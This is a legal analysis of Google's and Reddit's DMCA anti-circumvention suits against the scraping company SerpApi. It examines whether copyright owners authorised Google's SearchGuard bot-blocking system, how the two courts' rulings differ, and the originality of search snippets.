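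The most noticeable deletions are the references to Google Maps and Google Shopping. In December, Google listed both as "search-related services featuring copyrighted content" and alleged that SerpApi sold dedicated tools for scraping them. The judge wrote in a footnote to her July order that both appeared irrelevant because Google had not alleged that either was part of Google Search. In August, Google instead described the content by category: music lyrics, merchants' product and business images and descriptions, and "all manner of user-generated content".

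SerpApi says that the Shopping and Maps theories "are gone" and that a narrower claim remains, mainly about images in Knowledge Panels. Google did drop its theories about those two services, but a merchant's photograph or a user's review is still part of its case if it appears on a search results page. Google also added song lyrics, which it had not mentioned in December.

Google did not say which categories in the longer list of content the licensing partner's agreement covers, or what the second provider supplies. The Privacy Policy might apply to users' photographs and reviews, and the Reddit agreement to posts. Google identified no source of permission for lyrics and merchants' pictures, unless the unnamed licensors supply them.

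Google also added a second Knowledge Panel to its examples, alongside the one for Willie Mays. The new panel, for the baseball player Babe Ruth, includes the label "Licensed by Google" and a photograph credited to the Donaldson Collection and Getty Images. PPC Land connects the addition to the judge's observation that only one of several images in the Mays panel was copyrighted. The new example shows more clearly that a licence exists, but Google did not allege that either photograph falls under any of its four sources of permission. The credit might suggest that Getty is the prominent licensing partner, though Google does not say so. SerpApi disputes that copyright protects either photograph.

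Google described licensing terms and identified two works, but it did not connect any of the terms to a specific work. This omission is more serious than the missing names. Google could presumably have fixed it from its own records by choosing a photograph that it licenses from the prominent partner and showing it in a search result.

Several other edits contrast Google with SerpApi. In paragraph 3, Google now says that SerpApi, unlike Google, does not crawl the web "in compliance with sites' permissions" or add any value to the content. Near the start of the complaint, Google says its own crawling follows websites' permissions and instructions. Google had already made the same point in the December version, in a paragraph about robots.txt, although PPC Land called the line absent from that version. The main changes are the direct comparison and its prominent placement, and neither helps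 to show that a copyright owner authorised SearchGuard.

Search Engine Journal also reported that Google now ties SearchGuard more closely to the copyrighted works licensed to appear in search results. Similar wording appeared in December, when Google alleged that SearchGuard controls access to works "licensed to appear in Google's Search results". In December, Google also cited rights holders' expectation that it would prevent misappropriation to show how scraping harmed its business relationships, and in August it used the same expectation to argue that rights holders had given their permission.

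### What Google left unchanged

Google left its account of how SearchGuard works and how SerpApi bypasses it almost unchanged. It had little reason to revise this account, since the judge had already accepted that Google adequately alleged circumvention. Google also kept its estimate of hundreds of millions of automated requests a day, its claim for statutory damages and its request for an injunction.

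Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google still alleged billions of circumventions without limiting them to pages that contain licensed content. The judge had permanently barred Google's claims over results with no copyrighted material. SerpApi argued that those claims were still "technically part of the pleading" and asked her to dismiss them with prejudice.

Google did not estimate how many of SerpApi's requests returned content that Google licenses, though it apparently has the records to count at least some of them. In response to a subpoena in Reddit's New York case, Google supplied data on how often SerpApi had reached results pages containing Reddit data. PPC Land reports about 784 million such pages from July 1 to 6, 2025, and 1.06 billion from July 7 to 13, or roughly 1.84 billion in total.

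These figures do not show how many pages contained copyrighted material. A page with "Reddit data" might show only a link or a few words too ordinary for copyright to protect, and the count does not show how many had photographs or lyrics. If even a modest share of the pages contained copyrighted material, Google could allege a very large number of violations from those alone. At the statutory minimum of $200 each, all 1.84 billion pages would come to about $368 billion for less than two weeks of scraping. Google therefore had little to gain from leaving the total unlimited.

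## Do the unnamed licences and the Privacy Policy show copyright owners' permission?

On August 24, 2026, SerpApi asked the court to dismiss the amended complaint with prejudice. It argued that none of Google's four sources of permission mentions SearchGuard, bots or any other access control, and that Google was therefore asking the judge to infer a permission nobody had written down. The hearing was set for September 29, and on November 9 the judge rejected all four sources. This report takes Google's replies from its amended complaint and the law, not from a brief opposing the motion.

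### Must Google quote its contracts?

SerpApi's first objection applies to all three contracts. Google paraphrased them and asked the court to infer from the paraphrase a right to run SearchGuard. SerpApi called that right a legal conclusion and relied on Bell Atlantic v. Twombly.

In Twombly, telephone and internet customers alleged outright that the large regional telephone companies had agreed to keep competitors out of their markets. But the facts they offered in support showed only that the companies had behaved alike, and each had its own reasons to do so. The Supreme Court treated the alleged agreement as a conclusion the customers had drawn from this behaviour. The remaining facts were consistent with a conspiracy but did not suggest one, so the claim failed.

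Google's allegations about its first licensor mix facts and conclusions. Anyone with the agreement could check whether it obliges Google to make commercially reasonable efforts to safeguard content, so that is a matter of fact. Whether this duty authorises SearchGuard is an inference. Twombly lets the judge disregard the inference if the facts do not support it, but gives her less reason to disregard the duty. SerpApi replied, correctly, that interpreting a contract is a question of law and starts with the text. But a judge can assume that a clause exists before deciding what it means, and US courts generally let a plaintiff plead a contract's effect without quoting or attaching it.

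The trial-court decisions that SerpApi cited support a narrower rule than the one it proposed. In Langan v. United Services Automobile Association, the court dismissed a claim because it could not tell "even generally" what the contract terms were, which suggests that a general description might have been enough. International Mezzo v. Airborne ECS supports SerpApi more, because the plaintiff had not alleged how the agreement defined the relevant terms and the court could not tell whether the defendant's conduct fell within them. Google likewise has not alleged how "unauthorized" is defined.

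SerpApi also made the July order sound stricter than it was. Its motion says that "without the text" the court cannot reasonably infer permission. SerpApi wrote the first half of that sentence and quoted the second half from the judge, who had asked for facts about the terms. PPC Land's report on the motion attributed the whole sentence to the judge.

On July 31, federal judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let Reddit's own suit against SerpApi proceed even though Reddit did not quote its agreement with Google. Internetcases reports that he gave weight to Reddit's allegation that its licences authorised partners such as Google to protect its data with technology. His ruling does not bind the California court, and Reddit was describing permission it had given, while Google was describing permission it says it received. But the ruling makes it hard to argue that a complaint must always reproduce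 the contract. Judge Gonzalez Rogers herself accepted in November that an owner's permission need not be a written contract, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

Google would still have been wise to quote the contracts. Federal courts can let a party file confidential documents under seal, and one helpful sentence from each contract might have ended this part of the dispute. SerpApi could give the judge Google's Terms of Service and Privacy Policy, which are public, but not the licences, so she could check Google's account of its weakest source but not of the other three. Google's silence does not prove that the clauses are unhelpful, since its licensors may have objected to disclosure, but without quotations the judge had little reason to read the paraphrases generously.

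### Can permission be implied?

SerpApi described the permission Google claims as "implied-in-law", a term for obligations that a court imposes regardless of what the parties intended. Google's argument makes more sense as a claim that permission was implied in fact, meaning that the licensors intended to give it but did not state it explicitly.

A non-exclusive copyright licence does not have to be in writing, and a court can infer one from conduct. In Effects Associates v. Cohen, a 1990 Ninth Circuit case, a company made special-effects footage at a film-maker's request and handed it over. The court held that the company had impliedly licensed the film-maker to use the footage, which would otherwise have been almost worthless to him. Section 1201 requires "the authority of the copyright owner" but does not say that the authority must be express, so Google can reasonably argue that an owner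 may also give it by conduct.

In Effects Associates, the court inferred permission from the owner's conduct, but Google alleged very little about what its unnamed licensors did. It said only that versions of the first agreement go back to 2017. It did not say, for example, that the licensors knew about SearchGuard, or that one of them renewed its agreement after January 2025 without objecting.

SerpApi sometimes confuses permission with obligation. It argues that the agreement does not authorise anti-bot measures because the first licensor could not force Google to adopt them. But a tenant who must keep a flat secure can usually choose the lock, even though the landlord could not insist on that particular model. SerpApi is more convincing when it points out that Google derives its permission from an obligation. If the contract does not oblige Google to keep bots out, Google needs some other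 reason to think that the licensor agreed to the measures.

### Does the first licensor own the works?

Google says its "prominent licensing partner" holds copyrights to millions of works. SerpApi called that wording a "deliberate choice" and objected that a company can hold copyrights as a distributor or aggregator, to market and sublicense the works, without owning any of them.

That accusation is unconvincing. Throughout the new paragraphs, Google uses "copyright holders" to mean the people whose permission the statute requires, including in paragraph 44, where it says it has their authorisation. SerpApi used the term in the same sense when it wrote, in a blog post announcing the motion, that Google is "not the copyright holder of what it surfaces". A judge who must read the complaint in Google's favour could easily take "holds" to mean "owns".

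Picture agencies often represent photographers who keep their copyright, so an agency's permission may not be the copyright owner's. The Copyright Act defines a copyright owner separately for each exclusive right, such as the right to display a work publicly. An agency with an exclusive licence to display a photograph therefore counts as the owner of that right, but an agency with a non-exclusive licence does not. Google could have addressed this in one sentence by stating that the partner owns the relevant rights in at least some of the works. It would still have to argue that the owner of the display right can authorise an access control, because access is not one of the exclusive rights the Act lists.

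### Who counts as "unauthorized"?

SerpApi's stronger argument against the first licence is that "unauthorized third-party access", which the licence requires Google to guard against, ordinarily refers to hacking. A company like Google keeps licensed collections on internal servers, and a licensor may want those servers protected without caring who looks at the pictures on a public results page. "Unauthorized" also cannot simply mean "unlicensed", because people do not need a licence to look at Google's search results.

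Google can answer that its duty is to safeguard the content as well as the servers that store it. A picture agency depends on licence fees, and bulk copying of its pictures from results pages may threaten those fees as much as hacking would. But the agency licensed the pictures so that Google could show them to anyone, without an account or a password. If the agency meant to treat people and bots differently, the contract should contain some sign of that, and Google did not describe any.

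Only paragraph 27 of the amended complaint explains what Google considers unauthorised. It says that Google's Terms of Service prohibit automated access to search results. SerpApi accused Google of applying this definition to its licences as if every licensor had adopted it, and Google did not allege that any had. SerpApi is right that the Terms show only what Google wants.

SerpApi then argued that there are only four possibilities, all of which defeat Google:

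1. The agreement contains nothing about automated access, so it gives no permission to block it.
2. The duty to prevent unauthorised access does not extend to automated access, with the same result.
3. The copyright owner decides which access is unauthorised, but Google has not alleged that the owner ever decided against bots.
4. Google decides, but Google has not alleged that the owner gave it this power.

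This list leaves out a fairly ordinary kind of contract, one whose general terms exclude bots without mentioning them. An agreement might let Google show pictures to people who use its search engine and treat all other access as unauthorised. Neither party would have to decide anything later. SerpApi has therefore not shown that every possible agreement defeats Google's case, but it did not need to, because Google had to allege facts suggesting that its agreement was of a kind that supported its case.

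SerpApi also gave too little attention to the fourth possibility. A duty to make "commercially reasonable efforts" usually leaves the method open, so Google could argue that the licensor delegated the choice of technology and that Google chose SearchGuard. SerpApi thought it "anomalous" for an owner to leave such decisions to Google, but an agency with millions of pictures may lack the expertise or the wish to choose a search engine's security software.

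This reply works only for the choice of means, because the clause lets Google decide how to keep out unauthorised visitors but not who counts as unauthorised. If the licensor was worried only about hackers, SearchGuard does not address that concern, because it screens visitors to a public page. If the licensor also wanted to stop bulk copying from that page, SearchGuard is an obvious way to do it. The answer therefore depends on how the contract defines "unauthorized", or on evidence of what the parties understood by it, and Google provided neither although it had the contract.

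### Does a ban on downloads authorise an access control?

Google says the second unnamed licensor requires it to prevent third parties from downloading the licensed content. SerpApi replied that "an anti-download provision is not an anti-access provision". Downloading is a form of copying, which Section 106 of the Copyright Act reserves to the copyright owner, while Section 1201(a) protects only measures that control access.

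For example, a website might show a photograph to every visitor but disable the command for saving it. Visitors would have access to the photograph, and the measure would restrict only what they could do with it. SerpApi cited Hattler v. Ashton, in which a federal trial court in California held in 2017 that Section 1201(a) does not cover technologies that permit access to a work but restrict copying.

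SerpApi cited MDY v. Blizzard for the same distinction, but the facts of that case partly favour Google. Blizzard used a program called Warden to detect bots playing World of Warcraft. The Ninth Circuit held that Warden controlled access to the live game world, which players could experience only while connected to Blizzard's servers and subject to Warden's checks, but not to the game's code, which buyers already had on their own computers. A system that screens out bots can therefore be an access control. SearchGuard similarly withholds the results page until the browser passes a check.

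Whether a measure controls access or copying depends on what it does, not on why the owner wanted it. An owner who dislikes copying may authorise an access control because software that cannot reach a picture cannot copy it. SerpApi is therefore wrong to suggest that a licensor concerned about downloads could not have authorised SearchGuard. But that concern is weak evidence that this licensor did authorise it, because Google could limit copying without restricting access, for example by showing only small images.

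Read literally, the wording that Google attributes to the contract would put Google in breach whenever somebody saved an image or took a screenshot of a results page. SerpApi pointed out that Google's own lawyers had copied the pictures of Willie Mays and Babe Ruth into the complaint. It proposed two milder readings: that Google may not resell or sublicense the content, or that it may not put a download button beside it.

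SearchGuard fits none of these readings well. It does not satisfy the literal one, because it lets in ordinary browsers, whose users can save what they see. Google could comply with either milder reading without it. SearchGuard would make most sense as a response to a ban on automated or bulk downloading, which a content provider could plausibly demand. If the contract contains such a ban, Google left out the most important word, "automated" or "bulk".

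SerpApi also said Google had not alleged that copyright protects this licensor's content, that the licensor owns the copyright, or that the content appears in search results. Google can point to the start of paragraph 30, which introduces both unnamed companies as examples of copyright holders that license content to Google. That partly answers the first two objections, but it does not show that any particular work from this licensor appeared on a page that SerpApi collected.

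### The Privacy Policy and the Terms of Service

Google's Privacy Policy describes what information Google collects and how Google uses it. It does not mention copyright or SearchGuard. According to SerpApi, the word "license" appears only in "driver's license", and the policy contains no request for users' agreement to anything.

The policy's promise to prevent "unauthorized access" concerns information that Google holds about its users. The protections it describes include encryption, two-step verification for accounts, physical security and limits on which employees can see personal information. These measures protect private data and have little to do with a restaurant review that someone posted for the public to read.

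SerpApi overstated its case when it said that the policy does not cover the type of material found in public search results. The policy's examples of user content include comments on YouTube videos, which are usually public, so Google could argue that the policy covers some published work. But to establish permission to control access, Google would also have to show that users accepted the promise as copyright owners and, in doing so, approved measures to keep bots away from work they had published.

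A copyright owner uses a licence to permit someone else to do things with a work that copyright would otherwise forbid, whereas a company uses a privacy notice to explain what it will do with other people's data. Google's users grant it a licence in the Terms of Service, which SerpApi also filed. SerpApi described that licence as non-exclusive and said it lets Google display users' content but does not authorise Google to restrict access to its website.

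Google might have done better to rely on the Terms, because they contain the copyright licence. A user who accepts them licenses content for display on a service whose rules forbid scraping, and Google could argue that the user agreed to publish on those conditions. The weakness of this argument is that agreeing not to scrape a website is different from authorising its operator to block others from scraping it. In the amended complaint, Google cited the Terms for their ban on scraping, not as a source of owners' permission.

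SerpApi also drew support from Judge Engelmayer's decision in New York, although it had lost the main argument there. He accepted Reddit's allegations about its users' permission based on Reddit's copyright licence and its policy on public content. In a footnote, he declined to rely on a separate promise in Reddit's privacy terms to protect personal information, because such a promise does not itself establish authority to protect users' copyrighted content. That reasoning applies directly to Google's fourth source, and Google offered no obvious way to distinguish it.

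SerpApi also quoted Google's own argument from J.L. v. Google, a 2023 lawsuit over Google's scraping. Google argued there that web scraping does not collect "personal information" because the term excludes publicly available information. Google could say that the definition at issue in that case was different, but the argument is still in tension with using a privacy promise to justify guarding public search results.

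Finally, SerpApi noted that the user who uploads a photograph may not own its copyright. A restaurant owner might upload a picture taken by a professional photographer. This objection would not defeat Google's claim where users upload their own work, but Google did not identify any such user or work.

### An example with one photograph

The two licensed photographs that Google has shown the court are poor test cases. SerpApi says the Babe Ruth picture, from 1921, is in the public domain, and that the owner of the Willie Mays picture, from 1951, would have had to take steps to keep the copyright, which Google did not allege. (SerpApi's blog post goes further than its motion and says that the Mays picture is no longer under copyright.)

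Suppose instead that a photographer takes an original portrait of a footballer in 2024. An agency licenses it to Google, which shows it in a Knowledge Panel, and SerpApi gets past SearchGuard and collects the page. The clauses below are invented but resemble the terms in dispute.

| Clause in the agency's licence to Google | Would it show permission for SearchGuard? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google may display the photograph in search results. | No | The agency may want the picture seen by any means, or have no view about bots. |
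| Google must store the photograph on secure servers. | No | The duty concerns Google's internal systems, not visitors to a public page. |
| Google must not offer the photograph for download. | Probably not | Google can comply without controlling access. |
| Google must make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access. | Only if "unauthorised" includes bots | The clause leaves the method to Google but does not identify whom to keep out. |
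| Google must make commercially reasonable efforts to stop automated collection of the photograph from its results pages. | Probably | The agency has identified the conduct it wants stopped, and SearchGuard is an ordinary way to stop it. |
| Google may use technical measures of its choice to block automated access to pages that show the photograph. | Yes | The agency has expressly permitted this kind of measure, even though the clause does not name SearchGuard. |

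Even the last clause is enough only if the agency had the right to grant it. If the photographer sold the copyright to the agency, the agency is the owner. An exclusive licence would make the agency the owner of the rights the licence covers. If the agency has only a non-exclusive right to distribute the portrait, the photographer must have authorised the restriction, perhaps through a term that lets the agency set conditions on access when it licenses the portrait to others.

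Google would also have to allege that the clause was in force when SerpApi collected the page. It would not have to show that SearchGuard protects only copyrighted pictures, a requirement the judge rejected in July, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*. A claim based on a single photograph with a complete chain of permission could therefore have survived the objections about authority. Damages for billions of violations would require more than that photograph, because the footballer's photographer cannot give permission for anyone else's pictures.

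## Can Reddit give permission for posts that its users own?

A Reddit post in Google's search results depends on two licences. The user who wrote it keeps the copyright and licenses the post to Reddit, which licenses it to Google. Because Section 1201 requires the copyright owner's authority, Reddit's approval of SearchGuard is not enough for most posts. Users must have given Reddit the power to approve such a measure, and Reddit must have used that power when it dealt with Google.

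### From the user to Reddit

Reddit's User Agreement, which SerpApi quoted in its August motion, says that users keep whatever ownership rights they have in their posts. Users grant Reddit a non-exclusive, perpetual and irrevocable licence, which Reddit may pass on to others. The licence lets Reddit copy, adapt, distribute and display the posts, supply them to partner companies, and use them to train AI models. SerpApi called these "conventional exploitation rights" and pointed out that none of them concerns who may restrict access to a post.

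A copyright licence would not normally mention access, because controlling access is not one of the rights that make up a copyright. Reddit can instead argue from its power to choose its partners. If it may refuse to license a post to Google, it can presumably license the post on condition that Google keeps bots away from it. Users who let Reddit choose its partners have arguably let it set such conditions too.

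This power is limited because the licence users give Reddit is non-exclusive. A user can publish the same words on a blog, or allow SerpApi to collect them from Google. SerpApi would then have the owner's authority to get past SearchGuard for that post, whatever Reddit and Google had agreed. Reddit therefore has less control over a post than a film studio has over its DVD. This probably makes little difference to the number of violations, since few users are likely to have given SerpApi permission.

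SerpApi also relied on Reddit's Public Content Policy, in which Reddit says that most of its site is intentionally open to everyone, even people without an account. SerpApi called this "the opposite of a public access restriction". But it did not quote another passage of the policy, which appears in Reddit's October 2025 complaint against SerpApi and others. In that passage, Reddit objects to companies that collect public data in bulk through "unauthorized access (for example, by scraping or using data brokers)". Reddit's policy thus gives scraping as an example of unauthorized access, whereas Google never told the court what its first unnamed licensor meant by "unauthorized". According to the complaint, the User Agreement incorporates the policy, so users who accept the agreement also accept the policy.

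Read as a whole, the policy is consistent with allowing people access while blocking bots. It is weaker evidence that a partner may do the same on its own website, and SerpApi is right that the passages it quoted don't address that. Older posts are another problem, because Reddit has existed since 2005 and users who left before it adopted the policy never agreed to it. For their posts, Reddit would have to rely on the terms that applied at the time.

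Google cited neither document in its amended complaint, and left SerpApi to find the terms from which Reddit's power over users' posts might come.

### From Reddit to Google

Reddit and Google announced their partnership on February 22, 2024, the date of Reddit's registration statement for its stock market listing. The deal, reportedly worth about $60 million a year, gave Google's software direct access to Reddit's content for use in Google's products. Loeb & Loeb describe it as covering search results and AI tools. OpenAI also has a licence. The contract is confidential, but Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026) reports that partners must delete posts that users have removed, a term Google did not mention among its sources of permission.

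The contract may not govern ordinary snippets. Google showed extracts from Reddit for years before it paid for them, as it does with other websites, and restrictions in a licence may not apply to extracts Google could display without one. However, Reddit says its robots.txt file now bars every crawler it has not approved. Google therefore needs Reddit's approval to keep collecting new posts, which makes it more likely that their agreement covers search results.

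Google says the contract forbids it to enable others to extract and sell the content. SerpApi objected that extracting and selling are matters of copying rather than access, as it did to the second licensor's ban on downloads. Google also relied on Reddit's claim that it has always authorised its partners to protect its content, and on Reddit's later request that Google use technical measures against scrapers. SerpApi objected that neither statement is a contract term.

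SerpApi dismissed the first sentence as Google's altered version of Reddit's description of a contract that no court has seen. The criticism is fair if the sentence is meant to prove what the contract says. But whether Reddit gave its partners permission is a question of fact, and Reddit is well placed to answer it.

SerpApi invoked the parol evidence rule against Reddit's request. The rule generally prevents a party from using earlier or simultaneous discussions to change a final written contract. It does not ordinarily apply to what the parties say afterwards, and Google alleges that Reddit made its request about content it had already licensed. Google also did not need to change the contract, because an owner can give permission outside a written contract, as the judge accepted in November.

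So SerpApi's objection to the form of these statements is not very persuasive. A better objection is that Reddit cannot pass on more authority than it has. Even if Reddit clearly asked for technical measures, its request covers users' posts only if the users had let Reddit decide whether to ask for them.

A footnote in Reddit's complaint also suggests that its permission was quite general. Reddit says it learned about SearchGuard by subpoenaing Google. The subpoena also asked who was getting past Google's defences, which Google might not have disclosed voluntarily. But Reddit would hardly have needed a subpoena to describe SearchGuard if it had already examined and approved it. More likely, Reddit told Google to protect its content and left the method to Google.

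### Material that Reddit owns

Reddit needs nobody else's permission for posts it wrote itself, so a general instruction to Google might be enough for those. Loeb & Loeb report that Reddit claims to have written tens of thousands of posts and comments. The site holds billions, so Reddit wrote at most about one in 20,000 of them. SerpApi objected that Google had not alleged that any of this material appears in its search results.

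Reddit also claims the rights to the compilation of data on its site. Copyright in a compilation protects how someone selected and arranged the material, not each item in it. A Google results page typically shows a few sentences from one post, in an order that Google chooses. The page reproduces little or nothing of Reddit's arrangement, so the compilation right does not solve the problem that users own their posts.

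### Reddit's lawsuit in New York

Reddit sued SerpApi in federal court in Manhattan on October 22, 2025, two months before Google did. It also sued Oxylabs, a Lithuanian scraping company; AWMProxy, which it describes as a former Russian botnet (a network of hijacked computers); and Perplexity, whose AI "answer engine" answers questions using material from the web. Reddit compared the scrapers to bank robbers who cannot get into the vault and attack the armoured truck instead. In Reddit's comparison, the vault is its website, which limits requests and uses CAPTCHAs, and the truck is Google's results page.

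Reddit alleged that the three scraping companies collected almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material during two weeks in July 2025. According to figures Google supplied, SerpApi collected more than 60% of them. Reddit also says it tracked some of its data to confirm that Perplexity was using material scraped from Google. After Reddit told Perplexity to stop, Perplexity's citations of Reddit allegedly rose forty-fold.

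The defendants concentrated on ownership. In a press release carried by The Salem News, SerpApi argued that a company with only a non-exclusive licence cannot bring DMCA claims over its users' posts. It also told the judge on July 23 that the barriers in question belong to Google (Weld, 2026, *Web Scraper Seeks Toss Of Reddit Copyright Claims*). Masnick (2026), in Techdirt's *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, added that none of the defendants was a party to Reddit's deal with Google. That would be a good defence to a breach of contract claim, but Section 1201 applies even to people who have made no agreement.

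Reddit replied that copyright owners don't need a role in designing or running an access control, and that it had adequately alleged their permission anyway. On July 31, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let Reddit proceed with its Section 1201(a) claims against SerpApi and Perplexity, the two defendants that had asked him to dismiss the case.

He first had to decide whether Reddit itself had been injured. Loeb & Loeb report that he accepted three kinds of injury: harm to the copyrights in Reddit's own posts, harm to its reputation, and lost profits from a licence that Perplexity had no reason to buy while it could get the posts through SerpApi. The harm to reputation arose because users discuss subjects such as addiction and fertility more openly if they can delete what they wrote, and scrapers' copies undermine that protection.

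Judge Engelmayer held that owners need only have broadly authorised measures to control access, not the particular measure that a defendant circumvented. He relied on the rights users grant Reddit and on Reddit's agreement with Google. Reddit says this agreement restricts how Google may use the content and requires protection against unauthorised access. He therefore found it plausible that permission had passed from users to Reddit and then to Google.

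The rule is sensible, because otherwise a website would need fresh permission from millions of people whenever it replaced its security software. It is harder to apply to Reddit's users, because the licence they grant gives Reddit broad rights to use their posts but no express power to restrict access to them. The Public Content Policy helps to fill this gap, though a user could accept it without imagining that it applied to Google's website. Reddit only had to make its account plausible at this stage, and still has to prove it.

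SerpApi and Perplexity also argued that SearchGuard controls nothing because anyone can read the same results in a browser. In *Reddit's lawsuit is a dangerous attempt to expand platform power*, SerpApi compared its methods to reading in a library. Judge Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to facial recognition that opens a front door only for residents. This comparison is somewhat generous to Reddit, since SearchGuard admits any human visitor, not just a short list of known people. But a system that admits people and blocks machines still controls access by machines.

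He held that Perplexity could itself be liable for circumvention because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the terms of the searches and ran the queries. Perplexity responded, according to Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*, that Reddit wants to control public pages it does not own with a security tool it did not create. Reddit neither owns the pages nor created the tool, but the ruling allows a company in that position to sue if the owners' permission extends to the tool.

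The judge dismissed Reddit's claim under Section 1201(b), which covers measures that protect an owner's rights in a work, because he found that SearchGuard blocks access but does not control how people use the content once they have it. Google would face the same problem if it tried to avoid the question of permission by suing under subsection (b), whose definition does not mention the owner's authority. The judge also dismissed Reddit's state-law claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment because they were essentially about copying, which federal copyright law governs. Reddit's claim that the defendants conspired to violate the DMCA survived.

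### Does copyright protect a snippet?

The posts are often original enough for copyright, but Judge Engelmayer held that the snippets themselves must qualify, since Google displays only the snippets. In Reddit's case, they seemed to be no more than a few sentences long, each taken from a single post or comment.

SerpApi (2026) argued in its New York motion that "Reddit data" are not protected works. The judge disagreed that snippets are always too short to be protected. US copyright law does not protect "words and short phrases", but he read that rule as covering expressions of one to four words, such as names, titles and slogans. Longer text needs only minimal creativity to be protected, and he found it plausible that at least some of the snippets have it.

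Whether copyright protects an extract from a Reddit post depends on its wording. Reddit's complaint shows SerpApi's service returning Reddit extracts in response to a search for "classic movies". An extract that gives only a film's title and release date would state facts, which nobody can own. Two sentences mocking the film's ending would probably be protected. If Reddit wants damages for each violation, it may therefore have to sort protected extracts from unprotected ones across billions of results pages.

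Google made its own case harder in California because its amended complaint does not identify any Reddit post in its search results, whereas Reddit had made allegations about specific posts, as SerpApi acknowledged. SerpApi understated the New York ruling when it said the court had merely "deferred" the question of copyright. The judge found protection plausible, although he did not finally decide the question for any post.

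### Where the two courts differ

The rulings of July 20 and July 31 had opposite results, but the judges agreed on more than this suggests.

| Question | California: Google v. SerpApi | New York: Reddit v. SerpApi | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company sue without owning the works? | Yes, if a violation injured it | Yes, if a violation injured it | None |
| Did the complaint adequately allege circumvention? | Yes | Yes | None |
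| Must copyright owners have authorised the measure? | Yes | Yes, but broad permission is enough | Possibly law: the July order in California did not say how specific permission must be |
| What did the plaintiff offer as evidence of permission? | In July, only the existence of licences; in August, descriptions of their terms | Users' terms and restrictions in the Google contract | Pleading |
| Did the results contain copyrighted material? | Some did not, and the judge permanently dismissed claims over those | At least some snippets plausibly did | Mostly pleading |
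| Must circumvention be linked to copyright infringement? | No, under the Ninth Circuit's decision in MDY v. Blizzard | Left open, because Reddit had alleged a link | Law, with no effect on either result |

Judge Engelmayer attributed the different results to what the plaintiffs had pleaded. Google had said only that it had licences, while Reddit had described restrictions in them. PPC Land gave a similar explanation in August. It was convincing then, but Google's amendment weakened it. In the amendment, Google described the same Reddit agreement and quoted Reddit's complaint, but the California court still found the agreement insufficient in November.

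Google added terms for the licence between Reddit and itself, but not for the one between users and Reddit. It also identified no posts, and *Google Falls Short In Renewed SerpApi Scraping Suit* (Weld, 2026) reported that the California judge could not infer that the content was creative enough for protection. These gaps explain only part of the difference between the two rulings. Reddit needs no permission from users for posts it wrote itself, so a court that accepts broad permission could have found Google's allegations about authority over those posts sufficient. The two judges may therefore also disagree about how much permission a court can infer from a general duty to protect content. Appeals would go to different courts, the Ninth Circuit for Google's case and the Second Circuit for Reddit's.

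The contract may matter more in New York than it has in California. Reddit's main claims have survived the motion to dismiss, so Reddit can expect discovery demands for its contract with Google, on which its claim of permission partly depends. SerpApi could then read the terms that Google has only paraphrased, although a confidentiality order would probably restrict how SerpApi could use them in the California case.

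## Why did the court reject the amended complaint in November 2026?

Chief Judge Gonzalez Rogers granted SerpApi's second motion to dismiss on November 9, 2026. She found that Google had still not alleged facts showing that copyright owners permitted SearchGuard. According to Weld, she also could not infer that the content at issue was creative enough for copyright to protect. Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that she did not rule that SerpApi's scraping is lawful. She let Google amend its complaint again.

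The finding on creativity meant that Google had more to fix than it had seemed in July. For results pages with licensed images, Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi* had mentioned only the missing permission. SerpApi read the July order more broadly, saying the judge had given Google "two jobs": to identify the copyrighted works, and to show that their owners had authorised the use of SearchGuard to protect them. The November ruling suggests that she largely agreed with this reading.

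### What the judge found missing from each source of permission

Novaknown reported that the judge rejected all four of Google's sources, but it mostly paraphrased her reasons, so the outcome is more certain than the reasoning.

The judge called the allegations about the "prominent licensing partner" "bare and conclusory", according to Novaknown. Judges use such phrases for legal conclusions that lack supporting facts. She was most likely referring to Google's claim that its duty to safeguard the partner's content authorised SearchGuard, because that claim is plainly an inference. If she also disregarded the duty itself, SerpApi won a broader ruling, close to a rule that plaintiffs who rely on a contract must show the court its wording.

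Novaknown's list of rulings gives no separate reason for rejecting the allegations about the second unnamed licensor, which Google says forbids downloads. Google had written only one sentence about this company and had not said when the agreement began. A judge who found the allegations about the first licensor too thin was very unlikely to accept these.

In Novaknown's paraphrase, the Reddit licence "doesn't show owners authorised SearchGuard". If the paraphrase is accurate, the problem was probably with users' posts, since Google had described no terms between Reddit and its users.

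The judge reportedly held that the Privacy Policy is not permission from anyone. On that view, the policy would not help Google even with users who took their own pictures. SerpApi had made the narrower objection that the person who uploads a photograph may not own it.

According to Novaknown, the July and November orders also included a ruling in Google's favour, that owners' permission need not be a written contract. Google could therefore rely on a letter or a meeting in which an agency approved of blocking bots, without disclosing the financial terms of a licence. It would still have to say who gave the approval, when, and for which works. Google's allegation that Reddit asked for technical measures failed despite this ruling, presumably because Reddit does not own most of the posts.

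The judge accepted in July that Google does not have to own what SearchGuard protects. Novaknown is therefore wrong to conclude that Google cannot show that SearchGuard "protects anything Google owns".

### The originality requirement

Section 102 of the Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship". The Supreme Court explained the word "original" in Feist v. Rural, a 1991 case in which a publisher had copied listings from a telephone company's directory. The Court held that a work is original if the author created it independently and with at least minimal creativity. The directory's alphabetical list of names and numbers failed this test, regardless of how much effort the telephone company had spent collecting them.

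Google has stressed how much it invests in licensed content and in SearchGuard, but under Feist, that spending does not make the content original. A licence fee also does not prove that copyright exists, because a company may pay for facts just to get them quickly and in a convenient format.

The originality standard is low, and photographs usually meet it. In 1884, the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, the clothes and the lighting. In 2000, the Ninth Circuit held in Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits that even advertising photographs of a vodka bottle were original enough.

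Of the kinds of content Google listed in August, most product photographs would probably qualify for protection under the vodka-bottle decision, and most lyrics would qualify easily. Written product descriptions are less predictable, because a list of a kettle's dimensions and materials states facts, while a paragraph of sales copy about it may be protected. Naming these categories therefore did not show that any particular item qualifies.

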